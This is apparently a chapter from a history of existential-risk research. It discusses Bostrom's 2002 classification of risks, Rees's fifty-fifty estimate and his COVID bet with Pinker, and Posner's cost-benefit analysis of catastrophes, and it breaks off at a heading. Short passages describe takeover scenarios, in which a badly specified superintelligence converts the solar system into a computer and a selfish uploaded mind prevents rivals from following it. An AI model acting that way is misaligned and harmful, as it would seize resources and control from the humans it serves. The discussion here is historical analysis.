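Bostrom called the first atomic test the first existential risk that people had created. The fear that it would ignite the atmosphere was groundless, but he counted the test as a risk because nobody could be certain of this at the time. People have to decide based on what they know, so a surgeon who removes a suspicious lump has not made a mistake if it proves harmless.

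This standard is broad. Bostrom wrote that nuclear war qualifies as an existential risk as long as we can't be sure that it would leave survivors. He also included the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and that someone will switch it off. A threat can therefore meet the definition and still be too improbable to bother with, so deciding which threats deserve attention also requires estimating how likely each one is. Those estimates were the weak point of Leslie's book too.

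### Why experience doesn't help

People learned to handle most dangers by living through them. Bostrom listed examples including earthquakes, smallpox, Chernobyl and the world wars, and called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since none had determined the fate of the species. (Beard and Torres took the title of their history from this line.) Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so people have to prevent it the first time, with no past example to guide them, and accept the costs in advance.

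Bostrom gave three more reasons why the usual arrangements would fail. Institutions, moral norms and fears developed in response to smaller disasters, so they may be poorly suited to existential risks. Safety from extinction is also a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. Finally, the harm extends to future generations, who have no say in today's decisions. How much this adds to the total harm depends on how much one discounts future benefits.

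Leslie had argued that extinction would be bad and might be near. Bostrom added an explanation of why competent governments and markets would still do too little about it. He somewhat overstated the point about trial and error, as one of his footnotes suggests. Small asteroids hit the Earth fairly often, and scientists use those impacts to estimate the odds of a large one. Something similar may be possible for disease, since ordinary epidemics give some practice. It's harder to see what the small version of a hostile superintelligence would be, and Bostrom thought that most of the serious risks had no precedent.

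### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes by outcome. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and partly from the title of a book on general relativity.

In what Bostrom called a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or malice. An engineered virus might cause this if it spread for a long time before causing symptoms and then killed nearly everyone. Bostrom pointed to Australian researchers who had been trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control. They accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and published their method.

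A crunch leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from developing into what Bostrom called posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives. For example, if a disaster destroyed modern industry, the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs.

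In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable comes about. In Bostrom's main example, scientists copy a human mind into a computer, where it can run faster and redesign itself. Each improved version is better at making further improvements, so the mind soon becomes vastly more capable than anyone else. If it is selfish, it can stop others from following and arrange the future as it likes.

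In a whimper, the most intricate of the four, a posthuman civilisation slowly loses whatever made it worth having. Bostrom explained in an appendix how competition could cause this. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve fast. Some would spend part of their resources on what he called hobbies, which are things we value but that earn nothing. Others would spend everything on growth and gradually crowd the hobbyists out. The winners might not even be conscious. Society could tax the non-hobbyists to keep the contest fair, but any group that refused the tax would outgrow the rest. Bostrom concluded that the only protection might be a single decision-maker at the top, which he called a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

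A singleton strong enough to prevent the whimper could also lead to a misguided world government, which Bostrom listed among his crunches, or a repressive one, which he listed among his shrieks. He did not explain how to avoid these outcomes while keeping the protection.

The classes also depend on a view of what the future is for. If humanity stayed much as it is now for a million years, at peace and in comfort, Bostrom would have to call that a crunch, though most people probably wouldn't call it a catastrophe. His list includes "technological arrest". He also noticed a related difficulty. Many people now alive would like to become posthuman, and if their wishes count for enough, a delay of eighty years would be an existential disaster, since almost all of them would die before then. He left that question open.

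### Nanotechnology first, superintelligence fourth

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered disease. Below these he put nanotechnology accidents, something unforeseen, physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and finally runaway global warming.

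Bostrom described robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Someone who released them could destroy the biosphere. He thought such a robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period in which anyone with the technology could kill everyone. Regulation would be difficult because, unlike nuclear weapons, the robots would need no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. Rival states might also race to arm themselves, and in a crisis each would have a reason to strike first.

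Nuclear war was a more familiar danger, but Bostrom was unsure it would kill everybody, because the climatic effects were uncertain and it was unclear whether survivors could last in Stone Age conditions. The simulation came third because of an argument he had just developed. If future civilisations run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours are simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that ours are too. He admitted that listing this next to nuclear war might look frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument.

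In the fourth entry, which is one paragraph long, Bostrom imagined people telling a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. It does this because its makers specified its goal badly, not out of malice. Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky for further analysis.

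In 2025 and 2026 few people in the field would defend this order. Artificial intelligence is the leading concern, engineered pandemics are close behind, and self-copying robots get little attention. The change was under way well before then. Beard and Torres, whose history stops in 2020, describe effective altruists giving priority to controlling superintelligence and then to biological risks. Ough says that AI risk and AI governance grew most among the subjects that Bostrom's later institute started. The two orders are not fully comparable, because Bostrom ranked dangers by probability, while effective altruists also ask how neglected a problem is and how much extra work would help. A risk can therefore rise on their list without anyone judging it more likely. Even so, nanotechnology's first place in Bostrom's ranking seems to reflect the time, and perhaps the audience in Palo Alto.

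### At least 25 per cent

Bostrom described two ways of estimating the overall danger. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability, add the figures and subtract the total from one. This is correct if each figure is the chance that one particular disaster happens before any of the others, though it differs from the actuaries' method that Bracewell had recommended to Leslie. The difference had no practical effect, because Bostrom gave no figures for individual risks.

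The indirect way uses general facts about the world. We see no sign of other civilisations, so there must be at least one extremely improbable step between a planet like ours and a species that colonises space visibly. The economist Robin Hanson had named this step the Great Filter. We may have been lucky enough to pass it already, perhaps at the origin of life. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails soon afterwards. Bostrom thought the evidence was consistent with a filter in the past, so it was little guide to our prospects. But he argued that traces of independent life on another planet would be very bad news, since they would suggest that the early steps are easy.

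He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far. Observers can exist only where life has lasted long enough to produce them, so they will find a history of survival behind them however dangerous planets generally are. Bostrom suspected that fiction might also mislead people through a "good-story bias". A film in which everyone suddenly dies without warning would be dull, while one in which heroes defeat an army of robots is exciting, so people may come to find the robots more plausible. He was less sure what to make of psychological research on risk. About three-quarters of motorists believe they are safer than the typical driver, but he doubted that findings about personal risks could simply be applied to risks facing the species.

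Bostrom concluded that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and said he had no room to elaborate, so readers can't reconstruct how he reached it. The figure isn't comparable with Leslie's 30%, which was for extinction within five centuries. Bostrom's covers any existential disaster at any time, including a future in which people survive but never become posthuman. Two people who agree about the physical dangers could therefore give very different numbers because they disagree about what counts as a disaster. Bostrom didn't need the figure to be accurate, because he thought even a probability of about 1% would justify serious attention, given how much was at stake.

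### What he wanted done

Some of Bostrom's proposals were modest. He wanted more research on existential risks, more money for tracking asteroids, a public watchdog to commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments, and better monitoring of epidemics. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. Nuclear war was second on his list of risks, but he had nothing to add to the existing literature on it. He also proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster.

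The paper's most original proposal was what Bostrom called differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but thought that governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should speed up protective ones, such as vaccines, and slow down dangerous ones, such as biological weapons. On the same principle, he recommended developing superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

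That argument works only if waiting would not make superintelligence much safer. If researchers could use the extra years to learn how to give a machine the right goals, an early arrival has a disadvantage that Bostrom left out. The recommendation is also much less appealing to anyone who thinks superintelligence is more dangerous than nanotechnology, which is now the common view in the field.

Bostrom's most contentious proposal was to allow force against countries that refused to regulate a dangerous technology. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, a machine that can construct a wide range of objects atom by atom. In this scenario, designs for destructive robots are on the internet, other laboratories are close behind, and a reliable defence is years away. Most countries agree to temporary limits and monitoring, but a few refuse. Bostrom argued that the others should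 first try persuasion and, if it failed, threaten or use force, even pre-emptively. In his view, developing the technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression. He added that it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, since many of them would bear little or no responsibility.

Bostrom stipulated that catastrophe was almost certain, and on that assumption it is hard to object to this. A real government, though, would have only a disputed estimate, perhaps no better supported than his own 25%, and its rivals would suspect that it wanted the technology for itself. He insisted that any intervention be no larger than necessary, but did not discuss who should judge whether the evidence was good enough.

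### Did the field begin here?

The first praise came from Brian Atkins, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence whom Bostrom had thanked for comments on a draft. In February 2002, Atkins (2002) called the paper "one of the more definitive works in this area" in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*.

Beard and Torres give two main reasons for dating the unified field to this paper. Bostrom looked at the threats as a whole, whereas earlier writers had tended to treat them one at a time, and he was concerned with lost potential as well as extinction and collapse. The first reason is hard to accept as it stands, because Leslie had surveyed the whole range of threats six years earlier and Asimov had done so in 1979. Bostrom called Leslie's book excellent and referred readers to its opening chapters for more detail on several of the bangs.

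Bostrom took other parts of the paper from other thinkers. His main source on nanotechnology was Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he cited for the self-copying robots, the point that they would need no rare materials, and the idea of a worldwide "active shield" against them. The Great Filter came from Hanson, as did a version of the whimper in which colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to spread. Beard and Torres think the passage on superintelligence echoes Yudkowsky. Of the threats near the top of the ranking, only the end of a simulation was clearly Bostrom's own.

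Their second reason is much better. Leslie's subtitle was "The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction", and a permanent collapse that left a few million farmers alive would not have counted as extinction. Bostrom's definition put such a collapse in the same category as an asteroid strike, which gave people working on either one a reason to read about the other. Beard and Torres call it perhaps the most canonical definition to date. But to make the category this broad, Bostrom tied it to an idea of human potential that many people don't share.

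The paper offered a definition and a set of problems, but these did not yet make a field. In 2002 there was no centre, no regular funding and hardly anyone who worked on the subject full time. Ough writes that the study of the gravest dangers to humanity was not yet an established academic discipline even in the first years of Bostrom's institute, which opened in 2005. It seems fairer to date the concept to this paper and the field to when universities began employing people to work on it.

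## What did Martin Rees contribute as a scientist?

Unlike the philosophers Leslie and Bostrom, Martin Rees was a scientist. He was a Cambridge cosmologist who had worked on black holes and the early universe, and one of Britain's most prominent scientists. He had held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal since 1995. In May 2003 he published *Our Final Century: Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, which appeared in the United States as *Our Final Hour*.

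Other people had already identified most of the dangers that Rees described in *Our final hour* (2003), including engineered diseases, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and accidents in high-energy physics. The book also has chapters on asteroid impacts, human damage to the Earth and "the doomsday philosophers". The philosopher A. C. Grayling thought it mattered who was issuing the warning, and in *Apocalypse Now* he told readers that the book was no "futurological diatribe" but the calm and well-informed work of a distinguished scientist.

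### What the fifty-fifty estimate is about

In the book's most famous sentence, Rees gives "our present civilisation on earth" at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. Tickell quoted it in a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The estimate concerns present civilisation, so a collapse that left billions of people alive would count as its end, even if their descendants eventually rebuilt everything. Bostrom would have called such a temporary collapse endurable.

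Many readers have taken the figure as the chance that humans will die out, and the book's subtitles and blurb encouraged this reading. The British subtitle was a question about the survival of the human race. Tickell's review gave another subtitle, "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and a blurb for the American edition gave humanity an even chance of surviving the next century.

Rees reached the number by judgement. He started from the Cold War, which many experts thought the world had been lucky to survive. In an extract on the site of the bookseller eCampus, he reported that some put the cumulative risk of Armageddon over those years as high as 50%. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, even if governments dismantle them, and Rees thought a new standoff could be as dangerous as the old one, with even bigger arsenals. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, he said that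 the danger of a full nuclear exchange had receded for the time being, but that a few weapons going off in a regional conflict had become more likely. He then added the risks from newer technologies. A 2003 Reuters story, copied by the review site Brothers Judd, reported his view that the odds of an apocalyptic disaster had risen from about 20% a century earlier to about 50%.

These considerations explain why he was worried, but they don't justify the specific figure of 50%. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific or academic value, though they accept that it drew the public and scholars to the subject. Their judgement seems right, because nobody can work back from the number to a probability for each danger, and people could disagree about whether "present civilisation" had ended even after the event.

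The same complaint applies to Leslie's 30% and Bostrom's 25%. Neither figure is about the end of present civilisation, so one person could accept all three estimates without contradiction. Tickell had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", which is no easier to check.

### Millions of fingers on the button

Rees's main contribution to the debate was his account of who might cause a disaster. During the Cold War, only a handful of people had the power to destroy civilisation. In an essay for *Times Higher Education* just before the book came out, Rees imagined ordinary citizens acquiring similar power. If millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, one irrational act, or even one mistake, could kill everyone.

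He suspected that such a world might be too unstable ever to come about, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. But long before that point, he expected millions of people to be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. A single "fanatic or weirdo" with the mindset of someone who writes computer viruses could do it without an organised network. The media would amplify the fear and the economic damage, and people would know that nobody could prevent the next attack. Rees thought that society might then corrode and regress. Civilisation could fail in this way with most people still alive, which probably explains why he estimated its survival rather than the species'.

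The argument depends on multiplying a large number of people by the very small chance that each will cause a disaster. If a million people have the means, and each has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a disaster in any given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1% a year, or about 55% over eighty years. If each person's chance is a hundred times smaller, the eighty-year figure drops below 1%. Rees gave good reasons to expect the number of capable people to grow, but he had much less evidence about how likely each of them was to act.

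Biotechnology fits this account better than nuclear weapons do, because biological work can be done on a small scale with tools that also serve medicine, while a bomb requires conspicuous, specialised equipment. In their article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), Rees and Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist, noted that many hundreds of laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and that some people modify organisms as a hobby. The two men thought that governments, and terrorists with definite aims, would hesitate to release a disease because they couldn't predict where it would spread. Rees and Pinker most feared a lone expert who didn't care who became infected.

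An accident could have the same effects as a terrorist attack, and Rees called such an event "bioerror". In 2007 an accidental leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock. Including error strengthens the argument because careful and well-meaning researchers might also cause a disaster, so the risk no longer depends on how many people want to do harm.

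### The bet

Rees had offered to bet on this fear before the book appeared. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), a feature in *Wired*, introduced readers to the Long Bets Foundation, which records wagers about the future and gives the winnings to charity. Rees predicted that bioterror or bioerror would lead to a million casualties in a single event by 2020, and he was waiting for someone to bet $1,000 against him. The foundation allowed only even odds, so someone betting to make money would have offered this bet only if he thought the event more likely than not. Rees later said he fervently hoped to lose.

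Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Under the final terms, the million casualties had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. According to the rules reproduced in *Better Long* (Ostertag, 2020), the bettors would use the highest figure from any of three health bodies, including the World Health Organization. The count would ideally include victims who needed hospital treatment and exclude deaths caused only indirectly by the pathogen. Rees therefore did not need a million deaths to win, although the Reuters story had reported that he predicted a million deaths.

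Pinker had written two books about long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease. He thought that people overrate disasters they can easily imagine, and that they see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive. On the Long Bets site he argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened. The successful biological attacks he knew of were small. Followers of the guru Rajneesh had made 751 people ill in Oregon without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five. A leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory had killed 66. In his view, few people want senseless destruction, fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug, and complicated plots tend to go wrong.

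In terms of the arithmetic above, Pinker was saying that each person's chance is tiny. Rees replied that averages can mislead when rare events cause most of the damage, as when a stock market crash wipes out years of gains. Both men accepted that pandemics and wars fit this pattern, so they disagreed mainly about how likely the extreme cases are.

COVID-19 then killed 1.8 million people in 2020 alone, according to Johns Hopkins University figures quoted in The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021). That commentary declared Rees the winner, but he had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker nevertheless agreed at once to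 wait for better evidence, as they recounted that June, and admitted they might never be able to settle it.

They eventually chose a different test. According to Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that the test came from the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) matches the test Ridley described, and the site resolved it as "No", so Pinker won under the rule they had agreed on.

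In *Wuhan wager*, Ridley (2024) argued that this would be the wrong result, because COVID-19 was exactly what Rees had predicted. Ridley had publicly championed the laboratory theory, so he was not a neutral judge, but his complaint about the test is a good one. Most of the agencies had taken no position and one no longer existed, so their silence was poor evidence about the virus's origin.

Other bodies have since given opinions that would not have counted. In January 2025, just after the deadline, the CIA concluded with low confidence that a laboratory origin was most likely (Klepper, 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). That June, a WHO advisory group reported that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, as 23 of its original 27 members explained in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

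Both bettors had moved towards the laboratory theory by the end of 2024. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin", and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. Pinker had agreed early on that a laboratory origin would mean victory for Rees, so he won the bet while thinking it somewhat more likely than not that Rees had been right. Rees said he hoped nobody would ever find out what had happened in Wuhan, because an identified villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

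### Should scientists hold back?

Beard and Torres place Rees in the tradition of concerned scientists that began with the atomic bomb. People in this tradition thought scientists bear some moral responsibility for what others do with their work. Some wanted to go further, such as the technologist Bill Joy, who wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up pursuing certain kinds of knowledge because the technologies that might follow were too dangerous.

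Rees devoted a chapter of his book to whether to slow science down. In the 2021 article, he and Pinker described research that makes the question hard to avoid. In 2011, groups in the Netherlands and the United States showed that they could make the H5N1 influenza virus both more virulent and easier to transmit. Supporters of such experiments hoped to prepare vaccines before the virus changed naturally, while critics feared an escape or a theft. The US government stopped funding this kind of work in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2018, a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that somebody could also make smallpox. Some scientists thought the team should not have published its findings, even if the experiment itself was defensible. Rees and Pinker thought that if anything counts as "dangerous knowledge", this does.

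In 1975 leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on which experiments with recombinant DNA nobody should do. Rees doubted that such an agreement would work again, because research had become more global and more commercial. He had argued since 2002 that governments could no more enforce rules on biotechnology everywhere than they could enforce drug laws. Overbroad regulation would also slow the search for cures, and the world loses 1.65 billion years of potential life to premature death every year.

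Rees and Pinker recommended tighter security and independent monitoring for laboratories that study lethal pathogens. This modest proposal would probably reduce accidents at known laboratories, but it would do little about a loner working elsewhere. They expected governments to face growing conflicts between freedom, privacy and security, and did not claim to know how to resolve them.

### Most of history may lie ahead

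Rees also had a cosmologist's reason for caring about survival. The Sun will last about another six billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Rees thought that the growth of intelligence and complexity might be close to its beginning, though people who know about evolution often still think of humanity as its culmination. He asked readers to imagine aliens who had watched the Earth for its whole history. They would have seen billions of years of slow change, and then, within about fifty years, an abnormally fast rise in carbon dioxide, radio waves pouring out of the planet and small metal objects leaving it for good. Over the next hundred years they might see silence follow, or life start to spread from the Earth through the galaxy.

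In the book he compared the present with the time when the first animals crawled onto dry land, more than 300 million years ago. Those animals may have been unimpressive, but their extinction would have endangered the later evolution of life on land. Humans might likewise be the ancestors of something much greater. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, a later collection of essays, Rees wrote that the Earth has existed for 45 million centuries and that this is the first in which one species can determine the future of the whole biosphere.

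If technology keeps giving individuals more destructive power, people in 2150 may be in at least as much danger as people today, so this century may not matter more than the next. Rees's claim that it does makes most sense if life is likely to spread beyond Earth fairly soon, because a single disaster could then no longer end all life. Nobody knows whether that will happen.

### Rees and Bostrom

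Rees and Bostrom agreed more about the distant future than their reputations suggest. Both hoped that humans might have posthuman successors, and both thought that losing that future would be a far greater disaster than the deaths alone. They differed more about smaller disasters. Bostrom called even the world wars ripples, and by that standard the million casualties in Rees's bet would have been almost negligible. Rees thought that an event of that size could cause civilisation to start unravelling, and he wanted to protect civilisation whether or not it led to anything greater.

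Bostrom and Rees also used numbers for different purposes. Bostrom published his 25% in a paper that mainly defined and classified risks, and its definitions did not depend on that figure. Rees's 50% became the best-known part of his book. Rees also bet against an opponent on a prediction with a date and a threshold, which neither Leslie nor Bostrom had done in the works that made their names. The bet's terms were clear, but they could not settle the dispute over what had caused the COVID-19 casualties.

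Bostrom's and Rees's audiences hardly overlapped at first. Bostrom tried out his ideas on transhumanists, while Rees had a trade publisher, newspaper reviews and an appearance at the Cheltenham science festival. In 2005 Rees became president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and entered the House of Lords. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2010 and helped to found CSER in 2012. His later books include *On the Future* (2018) and *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022).

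His message changed little over this time. When *On the Future* appeared, he told the *Sunday Times*, in an interview quoted by CSER, that humanity would have "a bumpy ride through this century" and would be lucky to avoid some catastrophic setbacks. He worried little about asteroids, because astronomers know that a strike is very unlikely. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, an interview fifteen years after *Our Final Hour*, he complained that many of the most important problems need global, long-term planning while governments concentrate on the short term. Rees gave up the title of Astronomer Royal in 2025 and kept his seat in the Lords.

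## How did Richard Posner apply law and economics to catastrophe?

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees had each estimated the probability of disaster, and Richard Posner also estimated its cost in money. He was a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a founder of law and economics, a school of thought that judges legal rules largely by whether their benefits exceed their costs. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) he applied that test to events that could end civilisation or kill everyone. According to Rosen's *Risky Business* (2004), the idea came from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which imagines the extinction of humanity in a world of bioterrorism and runaway technology.

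Posner divided the dangers into natural disasters, scientific accidents, unintended effects of ordinary activity, and deliberate attacks. He then examined one of each closely: asteroid impacts, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt climate change, and bioterrorism. The law professor Edward Parson explains the selection in his review *The Big One* (2007). Posner set aside self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent machines, which Bostrom had ranked first and fourth, because he thought they were decades of research away. He also dismissed natural pandemics, partly because germs spread better if they don't kill their hosts too quickly, and partly because humans had survived every pandemic so far. Bostrom had warned against the second reason, since people can only ever look back on a past that humans survived.

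### Voters, politicians and judges

In *Catastrophe*, a review of Posner's book, St. Cyr (2006) explains that Posner treated politics as a market in which politicians offer policies in exchange for votes. A politician gains few votes by preventing something that was very unlikely to happen anyway. Voters have many more immediate worries, and Posner wrote of an "economy of attention" that leaves little for asteroids. Some dangerous activities also have powerful supporters, so a politician who criticises nuclear power, for example, may lose campaign money. Scientists hesitate to publicise remote risks in their own work because doing so could hurt their careers.

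Private markets do no better, because a company would struggle to charge for a public good such as protection from asteroids. Courts usually award damages after the harm is done, but after an extinction nobody would be alive to bring a claim. A judge could forbid a dangerous activity in advance, but Posner thought that few lawyers knew enough science to assess the danger, and he blamed law schools for teaching hardly any science.

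He was also unimpressed by the public's knowledge of science. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) repeats some of the book's survey results, including that only a third of American adults know what a molecule is. Posner blamed scientists whose alarming predictions fail, too, writing that "after enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention." His example was Carl Sagan, who said in 1991 that burning oil fields in the Gulf War could have effects like those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which ruined harvests in North America and Europe.

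Stone found these psychological explanations surprising because Posner had long defended the traditional economic assumption that people are rational. Posner had once written that rats are at least as rational as humans if rationality means achieving one's ends at the least cost.

### Six hundred trillion dollars

Posner (2006) illustrated his basic method in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. He supposed that such a wave comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. He thought warning systems and public education could prevent many of these deaths for less than the deaths cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

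To make such comparisons, he needed a value for a human life. Economists usually infer one from the payment people demand for taking a small risk. If someone wants $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, dividing the price by the risk gives $7 million. Posner reported estimates of $4 million to $9 million for rich countries. For probabilities below about one in a million, however, he reduced the figure to $50,000, since people tend to ignore very small risks and most of the world is poorer than the people in the studies. He then took the six billion people alive and doubled the number as a crude allowance for future generations:

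12 billion lives × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Parson found the reduction from $5 million a life to $50,000 arbitrary. At $5 million, a person would pay $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. At Posner's figure, they would pay five cents, and Parson saw no evidence that people value their safety so little. But the low value makes the estimate of the loss cautious, because any precaution worth taking at $50,000 a life is also worth taking at $5 million.

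The allowance for future generations makes more difference to the result. On Posner's figures, a war that killed 99% of six billion people would cost $297 trillion, and extinction would cost $303 trillion more. The two steps in Parfit's comparison are therefore almost equal, whereas Parfit thought the second was very much greater. Posner counted six billion people who would never live, compared with Sagan's 500 trillion.

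Posner had a reason for not going further. Economists discount future costs and benefits because money invested today will be worth more later. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, a comparison Posner took from Parfit. Without any discount, the interests of future people would outweigh almost everything that people alive now want for themselves. Parson points out that Posner sketched alternatives to ordinary discounting but never used them in his calculations. The field's founders took a very different view of how much future people should count.

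### Working backwards from the budget

Nobody knows the probability of most catastrophes, so Posner proposed what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides the amount a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher, the government is probably spending too little.

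Posner's calculations, with later estimates for comparison, look like this:

| Disaster | Loss | Yearly spending | Implied yearly chance | Estimated yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills everyone | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | about 1 in 800 million | 1 in 250,000 |
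| Abrupt climate change (US losses) | $67 trillion | about $2 billion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 (Parson) |
| Bioterrorist attack on the US | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 (Parson's guess) |

The second row has the larger loss, although fewer people die, because the probability was above Posner's one-in-a-million threshold, so he valued each life at $2 million. Reason magazine reported from one of his talks that, for the bioterrorist attack, he multiplied 100 million deaths by $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering. In the climate case, an arithmetic error in the book made the implied probability ten times too small. Parson corrected the error and the spending figure, and concluded that existing spending might be about right.

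The method resembles a rule that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 negligence case. Under the Hand rule, people are at fault if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Parson objects that Posner compared total amounts, when what matters is how much good the next dollar would do. Suppose that spending E on a risk with loss L lowers its yearly probability P according to P = k ÷ Eᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how well the money works. The sum of the spending and the expected loss is then smallest when:

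E ÷ L = a × P

Posner's ratio therefore equals the true probability at the best level of spending only if a is 1, meaning that doubling the spending halves the risk. If a is 0.1, the right amount is a tenth of what his rule suggests, and if nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount is zero. Parson was fairly lenient about this because Posner used the rule only for rough comparisons. For the smaller asteroid, the implied and estimated probabilities differ by a factor of about 3,000, so spending would have to be extraordinarily ineffective for $4 million to be enough. The climate figures are too close together for the rule to show whether spending is enough.

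Posner had another method, which he called the tolerable-windows approach, for cases in which nobody can find the ideal amount to spend. Officials look for a range, or window, of spending. At its lower end, the benefits of spending more clearly exceed the costs, and at its upper end the costs clearly exceed the benefits. They can then choose any level inside the window. This requires much less precision than finding the ideal amount, but officials still need some idea of what the money would achieve.

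### The collider on Long Island

Posner applied his method to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began operating in 2000 and smashes gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people feared that the collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nearby nucleus and convert some of it into strange matter. If the growing lump stayed stable and negative, it could eventually consume the Earth and leave a sphere about 100 metres across. Posner compared this to what happened to the AIDS drug Ritonavir in 1998, when stocks began turning into a different, useless crystal form.

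*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on the conditions under which strangelets from a collider might be dangerous. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable, and form reasonably stable lumps, which is unlikely. They would have to be negatively charged, although theory strongly favours a positive charge. The collider would also have to be able to make them, which is exceedingly unlikely. If all these conditions were met, Glashow and Wilson wrote, "there just might be a problem".

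A year before Posner, Rees had discussed the danger that a particle collider might create strangelets. Posner added a cost-benefit analysis. He put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million and the loss at $600 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $60 million a year. Over ten years of operation, discounted at 3%, this comes to about $500 million. He put the scientific benefits at $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over the same period, and the cost of the collider at $1.7 billion. The project therefore seemed to be worth $400 million before accounting for the strangelet risk, and had a net loss of $100 million after.

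This result depends on very uncertain inputs. Parson explains that Posner got his probability by interpolating between the reports of two safety teams. One, at the European laboratory CERN, had put the yearly risk at no more than 1 in 500 million, and an early draft from the Brookhaven team had given 1 in 5 million. The average of those two is almost exactly 1 in 10 million, but both were upper limits, and Posner treated their average as an estimate. The Brookhaven team later changed its figure to 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion. Over that range, the expected loss in Posner's calculation runs from about $100 billion down to $10,000. The benefits are no more certain, since Posner himself suspected that they were close to zero. If they are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider barely breaks even before counting any risk from strangelets.

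Harvard's experimental physicists unanimously told The Harvard Crimson that Posner's numbers were wrong. One of them, Gary Feldman, said that comparing risks with benefits "is only useful if the risk is non-zero". His objection depends on showing that the risk is exactly zero, and Parson notes that even supporters of large colliders admit they can't definitively rule out a disaster.

### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

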